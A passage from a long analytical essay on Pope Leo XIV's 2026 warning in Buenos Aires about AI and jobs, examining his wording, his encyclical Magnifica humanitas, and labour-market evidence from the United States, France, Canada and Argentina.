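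Leo's forecast was cautious. He said "can" rather than "will", and gave no number, date or occupation. *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (NoticiasNet, 2026) gives a more alarming summary, in which Leo asks governments to avoid a massive loss of jobs.

### One Spanish adjective

In Spanish, the warning begins "la inteligencia artificial y la automatización desregulada". The adjective "desregulada" (deregulated) is singular, so read strictly it describes only automation, and AI threatens jobs even if it is regulated. Leo could have used the plural "desreguladas" to describe both nouns, but Spanish speakers often make an adjective agree only with the nearest noun, so the singular may also cover AI. The Royal Spanish Academy recommends the plural in such cases because the singular is ambiguous.

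News outlets handled the ambiguity differently. The headlines of Gestión's *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at Risk* (2026) describe AI as unregulated and omit automation, although Open Magazine's summary refers to "unregulated AI and automation". NoticiasNet kept the ambiguity by writing "automatización sin regulación", since "sin regulación" has no singular or plural form.

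Translators of the speech face the same problem. Italian and French adjectives have plural forms, so a translator can copy Leo's singular and keep the ambiguity. English adjectives don't, so their position matters more. "AI and deregulated automation" suggests that only automation is deregulated, while "deregulated AI and automation" suggests that both are.

On the narrow reading, Leo was warning against AI itself, and better rules might not save the jobs. On the wide reading, he was warning against a lack of rules, and a government could largely address his concern by making good ones. The wide reading fits his other writing better. In paragraph 156 of *Magnifica humanitas*, in the Vatican's English version, he wrote that innovation can be "an ally" of safer and more dignified work under the right conditions, and speeds up injustice without them. The headlines are therefore probably closer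 to what he meant than a strictly grammatical reading of his words. But they shouldn't have left out automation, since a supermarket can replace cashiers with self-service tills that use no AI.

*Desregulada* strictly means "deregulated", stripped of rules that once applied, though people also use it loosely for anything without rules. Argentines know the word from politics, because Milei created a Ministry of Deregulation in 2024. In Perfil's *El Papa también habla de algoritmos* (2026), the computing lecturer Antonio L. Martínez wrote that Leo proposes legal frameworks, independent oversight and a wider distribution of technological power, while Milei's government bets on total deregulation as a competitive advantage. It is impossible to tell whether Leo chose the word with the ministry in mind.

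### What "cannot replace" means

Leo's statement that an algorithm "cannot" replace human discernment has at least three possible meanings.

He may have meant that no program is *able* to judge as well as a person. That would be another forecast, and relying on it would be risky because programs already write software and read medical scans at the level of trained professionals and are still improving. He may have meant that nobody *should* let a program make certain decisions, however good it is. Perfil's *El Papa León XIV le puso un límite al algoritmo* (2026) interprets him roughly this way, since its headline describes him as setting a limit on the algorithm. Or he may have meant that something of *value* is missing even when the result is equally good, as when a man learns that a program wrote the condolence letter his friend sent him.

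"Intrinsic value" suggests the last meaning, at least for presence and effort. "Discernment" fits the second better, since Leo had warned in September against leaving to algorithms what belongs to human conscience. The headline in Famiglia Cristiana, "The algorithm does not replace man", is much broader than what he said. It is also false as a description, because companies do replace people with software, which is why he was worried.

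The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum defended the second meaning. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was disturbed when people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, such as the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied in a hostile review that using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that it would.

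To answer McCarthy, Leo's defenders need a reason to care about more than the result. They have three:

- *Responsibility.* A person who takes away someone's income should have to explain the decision and take the blame if it is wrong. A program can print an explanation, but nobody can sack it or make it ashamed.
- *Attention.* Some services consist partly in one person attending to another. A visit to a lonely man is an example, and so is confession.
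- *The worker's own good.* People develop through what they do, so a machine that takes over the task also takes away a chance to develop.

Responsibility and attention matter to the people a worker serves, and would matter even if everyone had a job. The worker's own good is a different kind of reason, but it applies to nearly every job, so it is no basis for choosing which work to keep. Taken alone, it would also be a reason to reject labor-saving tools as simple as the wheelbarrow.

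In paragraph 152 of the encyclical, Leo called it desirable for technology to relieve people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks, so by the "intrinsic value" of effort he can't have meant that harder work is always better. He more likely meant that effort on a task worth a person's time has value beyond what it produces.

*Presencialidad*, Leo's word for "presence", is an odd choice. It means being somewhere in person rather than online, and Argentines heard it constantly in pandemic arguments about reopening schools. In a passage about algorithms, he is surely contrasting it with having no person there at all, but an employer could quote his sentence to call staff back to the office.

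### A nurse, a call-centre agent and a benefits officer

Suppose a hospital installs software that reads the monitors at night and detects a dangerous infection hours before the nurse would notice. Patients would die if the hospital rejected it for the sake of human discernment, so if technology must serve ethics, the hospital ought to use it. But the ward still needs the nurse, because a frightened patient may want someone to sit with him. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Francis's approval, warned against using AI to replace the relationship between patients and those who care for them.

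Some research supports this distinction. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that people who described a difficult experience felt more "heard" by replies that AI had written than by replies from other people, but felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. Part of a reply's value therefore depended on a person having written it, which is close to what Leo claimed. People may mind this less as they get used to such programs, and for a patient on a ward with no nurse to spare, talking to a machine may be better than nothing.

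The software could increase or reduce the nurse's presence with patients. If it saves her two hours of paperwork a night, the hospital can have her spend that time with patients or employ fewer nurses. Managers make that decision, and Leo's sentence about algorithms gives them a reason to use the time for patients.

The *call-centre agent* is a much weaker case for Leo. She reads from a script while a program times her calls and scores her tone of voice. Most callers want a wrong bill corrected and don't care who corrects it, so they lose nothing if a program can do it in a minute. The company took most of the discernment out of her job when it wrote the script. Leo can still object to replacing her, but his objection has to rest on whether she can find other work afterwards.

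Some callers, such as a widow closing her husband's account or a man who can't pay this month, need someone who can listen and bend a rule. Many agents have no power to bend rules, so the moral argument supports having fewer agents with more authority rather than keeping the call centre as it is.

For the *benefits officer*, people usually cite Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government began in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned 13,000 dollars working half the year, and properly claimed benefits in the other half, would seem to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had reported no income. The government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

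But Robodebt did the work badly, and testing the moral claim requires a machine that does it well. Suppose a program decides disability pension claims more accurately and consistently than the officers do. That would not be hard in some offices, because people who judge claims differ a great deal. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and 88% with another. An applicant assigned to the harsher judge would have good reason to prefer such a program.

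He may still want a person to be responsible, because a refusal is an exercise of state power over him and he may have circumstances that no form covers. In paragraph 164, Leo asked that decisions of this kind be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". An official wouldn't have to decide every claim to meet that standard. A program could approve the clear ones at once and pass every likely refusal to an officer, since few people ask for an approval to be explained. The officer would need enough time and authority to disagree with the program, because someone who signs two hundred refusals a day can add little judgment of their own.

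In all three jobs, the moral argument supports keeping people in certain tasks rather than preserving whole occupations. It supports keeping a nurse at the bedside and an officer responsible for refusals, but many of the jobs Leo fears for have few such tasks, so his warning about jobs needs separate evidence.

### *Magnifica humanitas* on AI and work

Early in the speech, when he says that the structure of work is changing, Leo cites paragraph 150 of his encyclical, which is mainly about people who *keep* their jobs. Most of it quotes *Antiqua et nova*, which says that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, when the machines should support the workers. AI can also leave them less skilled, under automated surveillance and stuck with rigid tasks. The call-centre agent fits this description, but Leo said little about her problem in Buenos Aires.

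In paragraph 151, Leo wrote that "in some contexts" there is a legitimate fear of a large and rapid fall in the number of jobs. He thought some damage was already visible in many sectors, with very high pay for a few specialists and falling wages for much of the workforce. His general rule, in paragraph 152, is to protect employment. He wrote that higher profits cannot justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs". The word "systematically" seems to allow a company to cut some jobs to survive, but he didn't explain when job cuts become systematic.

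Paragraph 153 matters most for Argentina. In it, Leo distinguished rich societies, which automate fast and chaotically and need fewer workers, from places where underpaid labour and "partial technologies" exist side by side, leading to insecure work and forced migration. Argentina's banks and software firms resemble the first kind of economy, but with so much informal work, the country looks more like the second. A delivery rider whose app sets his pay, for example, has work, but AI helps to make it insecure. By Leo's account, many Argentines may have more to fear from worse jobs than from disappearing ones, so the warning that "so many jobs" are at risk describes only part of the problem.

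Paragraph 154 deals with a society that is technically advanced but employs only a small fraction of its people. Leo feared that such a society would suffer forced inactivity and cultural decline despite its material progress. The line in his speech about access to work as a test of any model of development comes almost directly from this paragraph. He also wrote that where work shrinks or changes radically, people must rethink its nature and its link with citizenship so that the unemployed can still take part in society.

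That sentence partly answers a critic in Catholic Stand, who complains that the chapter falls back on the categories of 1891 and 1981. Neither Leo XIII nor John Paul II had asked how citizenship would work if jobs became permanently scarce. But Leo XIV raised the question without answering it, and he didn't repeat it in Buenos Aires.

He also admitted, in paragraph 155, that the older remedies of Catholic social teaching, including unions, cooperatives and welfare bodies, are no longer enough by themselves. In the next paragraph he wanted societies to manage the change in advance instead of reacting after jobs are lost. He also attached conditions to every introduction of automation and AI, which, read literally, would include a small shop buying accounting software.

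### AI seen from the centre and from the outskirts

When Leo XIV met the popular movements in October 2025, AI was his first example of what people in rich and powerful places call a "new thing". He called this the "view from the center", as opposed to the view from the periphery. He said he wouldn't describe the new technologies in detail, but he pointed out the paradox that AI is now on the phones of millions of people, many of them poor, who still don't have enough food or a decent house.

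Leo's main complaint that day was that governments and experts discuss AI while the problems of excluded people come last. He wanted everyone to be involved in decisions about new technology, not only political, scientific and academic elites. He also said that mining coltan for electronic devices in the Democratic Republic of Congo depends on paramilitary violence and child labour.

Thirteen months later, Leo described AI as a danger to workers themselves. The two speeches are compatible, but they concern somewhat different people. A *cartonera*, who collects recyclable waste for a living, never had a registered job to lose and may reasonably think that a pope who talks about algorithms has adopted the view from the centre.

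AI could still threaten Verónica San Martín's work, though. Recycling plants in several countries already use it to guide mechanical arms that pick bottles off a conveyor belt, and members of cooperatives like hers do that sorting by hand. If a waste company installed the arms and won the city's contract, the sorters would lose their income. If the cooperative bought them, its members could sort more material with less strain and share the gain. In paragraph 9 of the encyclical, in the Vatican's Spanish text, Leo wrote that technology is not neutral in practice, because it takes on the face of those who design, finance, regulate and use it. The sorting arms illustrate his point, but their effect also depends on who owns them, and his list doesn't include owners.

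### What Francis had said

In his October 2021 video message to the movements, Francis made a series of requests "in the name of God" to drug companies, lenders, arms makers, technology companies and others. He asked the technology giants to stop exploiting human weakness for profit while hate speech, grooming, fake news and political manipulation spread. He asked telecommunications companies to make it easier for teachers to get online, so that poor children could learn during lockdowns. Neither request was about jobs. When addressing the movements, Francis connected AI with work mainly in 2024, when he cited automation as a reason for a universal basic wage.

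In *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis wrote that technological progress should not "increasingly replace human work". In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, he warned that AI was taking over jobs and might enrich a few while impoverishing many. John Paul II had written in *Laborem exercens* that technology is normally the worker's ally but can become almost an enemy when it replaces him.

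Leo's sentence about discernment also has a close precedent in what Francis told heads of government at the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024. Francis said that machines can choose between options using criteria or statistics, but humans can also *decide*, which takes something like wisdom. He wanted people to keep the power to decide about their own lives.

None of Leo's three claims is new, but he has given them a more central place. Francis dealt with AI in messages, speeches and a departmental note, while Leo devoted his first encyclical to it. In paragraph 17 he insisted that AI calls the categories of social teaching into question, and so is more than an extra topic for it. He also addressed the warning to employers, unions and popular movements together.

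Francis saw the same fear as a reason for a basic wage, but Leo sees it as a reason to protect jobs.

Leo's tone toward the companies is gentler than Francis's. In Buenos Aires he called on governments to act, and the AI passage as reported names no technology company. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), given at the launch of his encyclical on 25 May 2026, he thanked a "Mr Olah", presumably Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and accepted an invitation "to walk together", to listen and to speak. Conversation may get him a better hearing than Francis's public appeals did. It also carries a risk, because AI companies gain respectability from appearing beside a pope whether or not they change anything. Leo was at least frank about their power in paragraph 5 of the encyclical, where he wrote that private companies now drive technology with more resources than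 many governments have.

### Whether slowing automation hurts the poor

The main economic objection to Leo's warning is that automation has made ordinary people far richer, and that slowing it down makes the poor wait longer for those gains. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that around 1800 a worker needed about five hours to earn as much candlelight as an ordinary bulb gives in an hour. By 1992, earning the same amount of light took less than a second. Machines put candle-makers out of business, but hardly anyone would now give up cheap light to bring those jobs back.

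AI could do the same for services that poor people can't afford. A family in a village in Salta may live hours from a doctor and never have consulted a lawyer. Without a medical AI program, they would often get no advice at all, so a rule requiring a human to be present would protect a relationship with a doctor that they don't have. Supporters of Milei can add that investment will go elsewhere if Argentina regulates more strictly than its neighbours, and that poor countries need investment most.

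Leo accepts much of this. In paragraph 4 he wrote that technology has significantly improved living conditions over the centuries, and in paragraph 161 that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care and knowledge. He denies that these benefits reach everyone automatically, but he doesn't ask anyone to stop automating.

History partly supports him. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. Wages caught up later, but many handloom weavers had died by then. In paragraph 158, Leo objected more generally to waiting for growth to reach the poor "eventually".

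His deeper reply concerns what should count as progress. In paragraph 84, which he quoted in Buenos Aires, he said that a gain for some is not true progress if it harms nature, vulnerable communities or future generations. Economists often use a looser test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939: a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do.

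Suppose a bank replaces a hundred poorly paid cleaners and messengers with machines. Its customers save 300 million pesos a year, and the workers lose 200 million. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, this is an improvement of 100 million, even if nobody compensates the workers. Under Leo's standard, it is not true progress while the workers bear the loss. If the customers or the bank covered that loss, the change could meet his standard, at least financially. His standard therefore doesn't forbid the machines, but it requires compensation for the change to count as progress.

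Delaying automation can also harm vulnerable people, so Leo's test has consequences he might find uncomfortable. Registered employees in Argentina are usually better off than informal workers, many of whom pay high interest on loans. If a law kept bank clerks in their jobs by keeping small loans expensive, it would protect workers with contracts and hurt people without them, which would not be progress either by the standard of paragraph 84.

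## What the evidence says about AI and jobs

AI can lead a company to dismiss the people who do a task, or to keep them and stop hiring anyone new. Leo's warning covers both, but the evidence from 2026 is much stronger for a hiring slowdown than for dismissals. Almost all of that evidence comes from rich countries.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or alter. Exposure is fairly high for receptionists, bookkeepers and bank tellers, and low for building workers.

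They found no sign of mass job losses. Total employment in these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The researchers found no such difference among experienced workers.

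The decline comes from firms hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs, not from dismissals, since young workers in these jobs now leave or lose them less often than in 2022. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They give three reasons for caution:

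- *Education.* Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 percentage points to 9. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.
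- *The pandemic boom.* Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. They have since fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and about 13 of those points only undo the boom.
- *Other data.* Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and its margin of error includes zero.

The mismatch with the government survey is the most worrying of the three, because ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has since widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans for some kinds of work, but 19% may well overstate the gap for the country as a whole.

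### How a large gap can leave the total unchanged

One group can fall this far behind while total employment holds up. As an invented example, suppose an economy has 100,000 jobs and people aged 22 to 25 hold 10,000 of them.

| Workers | Jobs at the start | Jobs later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, in exposed occupations | 5,000 | 4,500 | −10% |
| Young, in less exposed occupations | 5,000 | 5,500 | +10% |
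| Older, in all occupations | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

If young people's employment in exposed occupations had grown like that of their peers, it would have reached 5,500. It is 4,500, about 18% lower. Total employment hasn't changed. The shortfall could have arisen without dismissals if firms left some posts empty when people moved on.

The American figure is calculated the same way. Exposed employment fell from 100 to 89 while less exposed employment rose from 100 to 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

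All 500 people missing from exposed occupations in the example could be working in less exposed ones, so the 18% gap doesn't mean that 18% of these young workers are unemployed. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer, for instance, might have missed out on that career but still have a job managing a shop. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the fall in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds dropped only 1.9%. But employment in every older group grew over the same period, in one case by 11%, so young people did fall behind.

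### France and Canada

The Banque de France, the French central bank, reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Permanent contracts matter a lot in France because landlords and banks often ask for them. But some of the young people affected may be getting temporary contracts instead, which is a smaller loss than having no job.

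The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research can't yet determine AI's overall effect on employment. It reports an apparent slowdown for young workers and some redundancies due to AI, mainly in finance and IT. It also warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. But according to a May note from the Banque de France (2026), euro-area firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, at least in manufacturing and services. Both findings could be right, because firms that are already growing may be quicker to adopt AI.

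The evidence that AI has reduced employment is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. A later Statistics Canada study, which the news site Head Topics covered in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, a decline that AI is unlikely to explain.

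Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 had passed 20% by mid-2026, according to the research centre CSLS (2026), which attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* found that vacancies had fallen most sharply in the entry-level jobs where young people are concentrated, such as cashier and shelf stocker, and a chatbot can't do the physical work of stocking shelves.

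Economists at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people now find it harder to get work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, though people still leave or lose jobs at about the same rate in both. The economists measured this change from 2019, so some of it may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

An Irish government report, described in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*, also found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly by hiring less. But employers do this in almost any bad year, because leaving a post empty is cheaper and less painful than sacking someone, so a hiring slump alone isn't good evidence that AI is the cause. A larger slump in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs is better evidence. Researchers have found this in the United States and France, but not clearly in Canada.

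### What exposure predicts

No comparable payroll study seems to exist for Argentina, so discussion of AI and jobs there relies mostly on exposure estimates. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores the American study uses, assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in an occupation. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. A bookkeeper with twenty tasks, of which eight count fully and six count half, would have an exposure of (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55%.

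A score of 55% doesn't mean that 55% of bookkeepers will lose their jobs. If AI halved the time a bookkeeper spends on 55% of her work, she could do the same amount in 72.5% of the hours, and her employer could manage with about a quarter fewer bookkeepers. But bookkeeping would also become cheaper, and small shops that now do without it might start paying for it. If customers wanted 38% more bookkeeping, firms would need as many bookkeepers as before. The score doesn't measure demand or whether firms will buy the software.

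The main estimate for Latin America comes from *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), an International Labour Organization (ILO) and World Bank study by Paweł Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* uses household and labour surveys from across the region to estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could affect 26% to 38% of jobs. It estimates that 2% to 5% of jobs are at risk of full automation, while 8% to 14% could become more productive. Most of the other exposed jobs could have either outcome. An updated ILO index in 2025 put about a quarter of workers worldwide in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% in the most exposed category.

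Five per cent of the region's jobs would still mean millions of workers, so these figures don't refute Leo. But an "exposed" job is not necessarily "at risk", since by this estimate most exposed jobs are not candidates for full automation.

Gmyrek and colleagues also found that nearly half of the workers who could gain from AI lack the digital tools to use it. The jobs easiest to automate are mostly office jobs, where people already have a computer and an internet connection. The losses could therefore reach Latin America sooner than the gains, which fits Leo's view that the benefits of technology don't spread by themselves.

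### The 465,811 lost jobs

Correo reported the speech alongside CEPA's count of 465,811 registered private jobs lost under Milei. That count almost certainly runs from November 2023, when Milei won the election, to July 2026. CEPA's provincial report in October used data to July, according to Diario Junio's *Crisis en el empleo formal* (2026), and El Diario Paraná's *Entre Ríos incluida* (2026) gives the next monthly total, to August, as 467,989.

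Argentine employers must insure their workers against accidents, and a state agency, the SRT, publishes the number of insured workers. CEPA subtracts the latest total from the November 2023 total. The result is a net change, so if one firm loses ten workers and another hires eight, the count falls by two. The register does not record why anyone left.

The word "private" is also probably wrong. Punto Biz's *Cómo evolucionó el empleo formal en las empresas argentinas* (2026) notes that SRT data cover both the public and private sectors, and CEPA's own tables include civil servants among the losses. iProfesional's *El empleo registrado cayó a su mínimo en 50 meses* (2026) reports that the official count of private registered employees had fallen by 246,312 by June 2026, little more than half as much. That is still a serious loss, but using the larger figure for private firms alone exaggerates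 it.

CEPA's *Análisis de la dinámica laboral y empresarial* (May 2026, with data to February) attributes the fall to the end of subsidies, looser labour rules, lower investment in traditional sectors and a possible shift into informal work. It doesn't mention AI. The largest losses it lists are in construction (about 75,000 jobs, or 16% of the sector's total), public administration (56,000) and manufacturing (56,000). Milei's government stopped most public building works and cut the state payroll, which explains the losses in construction and public administration far better than AI does.

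If AI were already destroying many Argentine jobs, losses should be unusually large in information and communications and in finance. Employment in those sectors fell by 4.7% and 4.6%, about the same as in manufacturing. This comparison is uncertain because the sector changes in CEPA's table add up to a net loss of about 88,000 jobs, while the stated total is about 328,000. CEPA doesn't explain the difference. The data provide no evidence that AI has affected employment, but they are too poor to rule out some effect.

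Argentina's difficulty in creating formal jobs also began long before ChatGPT. Private formal employment in May 2026 was about the same as in July 2016, according to Perfil's *La “década perdida”* (2026). González, Bonofiglio and Garriga (2026) report in *Informe sobre situación del mercado de trabajo N°19* that output in June 2026 was 5.5% higher than three years earlier. Rising output with fewer employees is not necessarily a sign of automation, because farming and mining led the growth and mining needs few people. Mining grew by 13.9%, the most of any sector in CEPA's table, but added only about 12,000 jobs.

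Critics of the government suspect that President Milei's labour reform is also costing jobs. Núñez (2026), in *Reforma laboral*, counts 59,035 private registered jobs lost since the reform took effect, 13,640 of them in August alone. But the timing doesn't show that the reform caused the losses, just as job losses since the release of ChatGPT don't show that AI caused them.

### Waste pickers, farm workers and domestic workers

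The workers Leo praised most warmly are among the least exposed to generative AI. Clerks score highest on the ILO's index, while cleaners, farm labourers and people who sort refuse score near the bottom, because a language model can't do physical work such as lifting sacks or scrubbing floors. In Latin America, the exposed jobs tend to be urban, formal and better paid than average. The scores cover only generative AI, so they don't measure exposure to other machines, such as robot arms that sort recyclable waste.

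AI could still harm *cartoneros* indirectly, through a chain of three steps:

1. Argentine firms hire fewer people for formal jobs because of AI.
2. Some people who would have had those jobs turn to informal work or self-employment.
3. They compete with the people already there, who then earn less.

Nobody seems to have measured step 1 for Argentina. For step 2 there is good evidence from an earlier technology, industrial robots. *The Impact of Robots in Latin America* (Irene Brambilla and colleagues, 2023) compared districts of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico between 2004 and 2016. Unemployment and informality rose in districts whose industries were more exposed to robots, relative to other districts. Robots mainly replaced formal employees, especially young and semi-skilled ones, and informal work kept unemployment from rising further. The numbers may not apply to AI, which is used mostly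 in offices rather than factories, but office workers who lose their jobs have much the same options as factory workers who do.

Recent Argentine job totals are consistent with step 2 but don't prove it. In *Más argentinos trabajan, menos lo hacen en blanco* (September 2026), Muñoz examined a minister's boast that Argentina had gained more than half a million jobs under Milei. Nearly all the growth was in self-employment, while formal wage work kept falling. In *Crece el monotributo* (2026), Reinhold reported that the country lost 116,866 registered jobs in the year to June 2026, while the *monotributo*, a simplified tax scheme for small self-employed workers, grew.

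The fall in registered employees and the rise in self-employed workers are sometimes close in size. CEPA's *Análisis de la situación del Mercado de Trabajo* (2026) reports about 201,000 fewer private registered employees by December 2025 and about 160,000 more registered self-employed workers. These totals don't show whether most of the dismissed employees now work for themselves, because nobody tracked the individuals. Some of the newly self-employed may be pensioners or employees with a second job, and others may do their old job for the same firm as contractors. People who pay the *monotributo* are also registered, so they aren't informal workers in the usual sense.

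Step 3 is plausible. If newcomers took up cardboard collecting as they did after the 2001 collapse, each collector would find less on the same streets. But cardboard also sells for less in a recession, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of extra competition. No one appears to have tried to isolate it for AI.

Domestic workers face a different risk, because their wages depend on other people's. A bank clerk who loses her job may stop paying a cleaner the same week. Registered domestic employment fell from about 630,000 in November 2023 to 600,000 in February 2026. CEPA reads this as a sign that households are cutting costs and that some cleaners now work off the books to keep their income. If AI did reduce office employment, domestic workers could be among the first informal workers affected, even though their own exposure score is close to zero.

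### Why past data may understate the effect

All of these studies describe how employers responded to AI that is already out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the share of problems AI systems could solve in a set of software engineering tests rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Current systems can do much longer tasks with little supervision. Firms take months or years to reorganise around a new tool, so employment figures for June 2026 largely reflect decisions about weaker systems.

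Better AI could also lead these studies to underestimate its effect on jobs. Researchers estimate that effect by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, and the most widely used exposure scores date from the time of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. If newer systems now also reduce hiring in occupations with low scores, hiring could fall in both groups without widening the gap between them, and the comparison would miss much of the decline.

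More capable AI need not mean fewer jobs, since it can also make people more productive and create demand for new work. But stable total employment up to mid-2026 is weak evidence about 2030, and the American researchers don't predict that the trends they found will continue. The data so far contradict the claim that AI has already destroyed a large share of jobs, but not Leo's warning, which concerned what AI *can* do.

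Low wages may delay the effect in Argentina, because software that replaces an office worker saves less money in Córdoba than in Texas. Low wages offer less protection to Argentines who write code or answer calls for foreign companies. If a client in Texas replaces its contractors in Córdoba with AI, they lose their work even though no Argentine firm has automated anything, and the insurance register shows only a drop in insured workers.

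## What Leo asked of governments, employers and unions

In Buenos Aires, Leo gave governments, employers and unions separate tasks and left nearly all the detail to them. He asked for access to work as well as decent treatment for people who already have it, so his requests were broad enough to cover companies that respond to AI by leaving posts empty. Rules against dismissal don't apply to that practice because nobody is dismissed.

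### Governments

Leo said access to work must remain a priority of public policy. He also wanted stable policies for full employment and social inclusion, and Kathpress reports that he called governments' commitment to them indispensable.

Full employment allows for some unemployment. William Beveridge, the British economist who helped design the welfare state, defined it in 1944 as always having more vacant jobs than unemployed people. Economists now more often mean the lowest unemployment a country can sustain without rising inflation. Neither definition suits Argentina very well, because a government there could get fairly close to full employment and still leave millions without a contract or a pension. In the second quarter of 2025, unemployment was about 7.6%, but some 43% of workers were informal.

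In paragraph 169 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo asks for labour policies that promote "continuity and the quality of employment" (the Vatican's English text) and give people realistic ways into the workforce. Half a million new self-employed workers would evidently not satisfy him unless their work was also reasonably secure.

The word "stable" matters in Argentina because employment rules there have changed often. Congress introduced a trial period for new employees in 1995 and changed its length in 1998, 2000, 2004 and 2024. An employer deciding whether to hire someone can't assume that today's rules will still apply when the worker leaves.

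Much of what Leo asked for is already in Argentina's constitution. Since 1994, Article 75 has required Congress to provide for "economic progress with social justice", job creation and the training of workers. But neither the constitution nor Leo specifies how to do this. Milei's supporters can argue that low inflation and fewer rules are an employment policy, and the unions can argue the same for public works. Because Leo set no target or deadline, his request is hard to refuse, but it is also hard to check whether anyone has met it.

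### Employers and the "structure of sin"

Leo called business a noble vocation when the social function of property and capital guides it. According to InfoVaticana's *El Papa, ante empresarios y sindicatos en Argentina* (2026), he then said a firm that judges its success only by profit is dehumanised and becomes "a structure of sin that generates exclusion".

Latin American bishops were already describing social injustice as a "situation of sin" in 1968. John Paul II gave "structures of sin" its present meaning in his encyclical *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987). He was wary of theologians who blamed economic systems and seemed to excuse the people in them, so he insisted that every such structure begins with somebody's choices. Roughly, it develops like this:

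1. A manager at a clothing brand does something wrong for gain. She buys from workshops that keep their seamstresses off the books.
2. Her choice becomes routine. The brand sets its prices on the assumption of unregistered labour, and rivals do the same to keep up.
3. The routine puts pressure on people who would rather behave decently. A new buyer who insists on registered workshops misses her targets and loses her job.
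4. The wrong continues although few of the people involved want it, and each of them can say that there was no alternative.

In *Centesimus annus* (1991), John Paul II described profit as legitimate and as a sign that a business is working well, but he wrote that a firm can have its accounts in order while humiliating its workers.

The economist Milton Friedman took the opposite view in a 1970 essay. He argued that managers who pursue social aims spend other people's money, and that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits within the rules. Friedman would also fault the clothing brand if it knowingly relies on illegal workshops. He and Leo disagree about harm that is legal, such as when a profitable firm dismisses people it could easily retrain. Leo thinks the employer has to answer for that, while Friedman would leave it to the law.

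Step 3 is a problem for Leo, though. If a decent buyer loses out to competitors, appealing to her conscience won't achieve much, and only a rule that also binds the brand's rivals will protect her. His request to employers therefore depends a good deal on his request to governments.

Leo used similar language after the journey and didn't aim it only at Argentine company owners. *León XIV llama a denunciar las estructuras que generan miseria* (Canales, 2026) reported that he urged people to denounce structures that produce misery and questioned a logic of profit that turns a person into a cog in the economy.

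### Enrique Shaw

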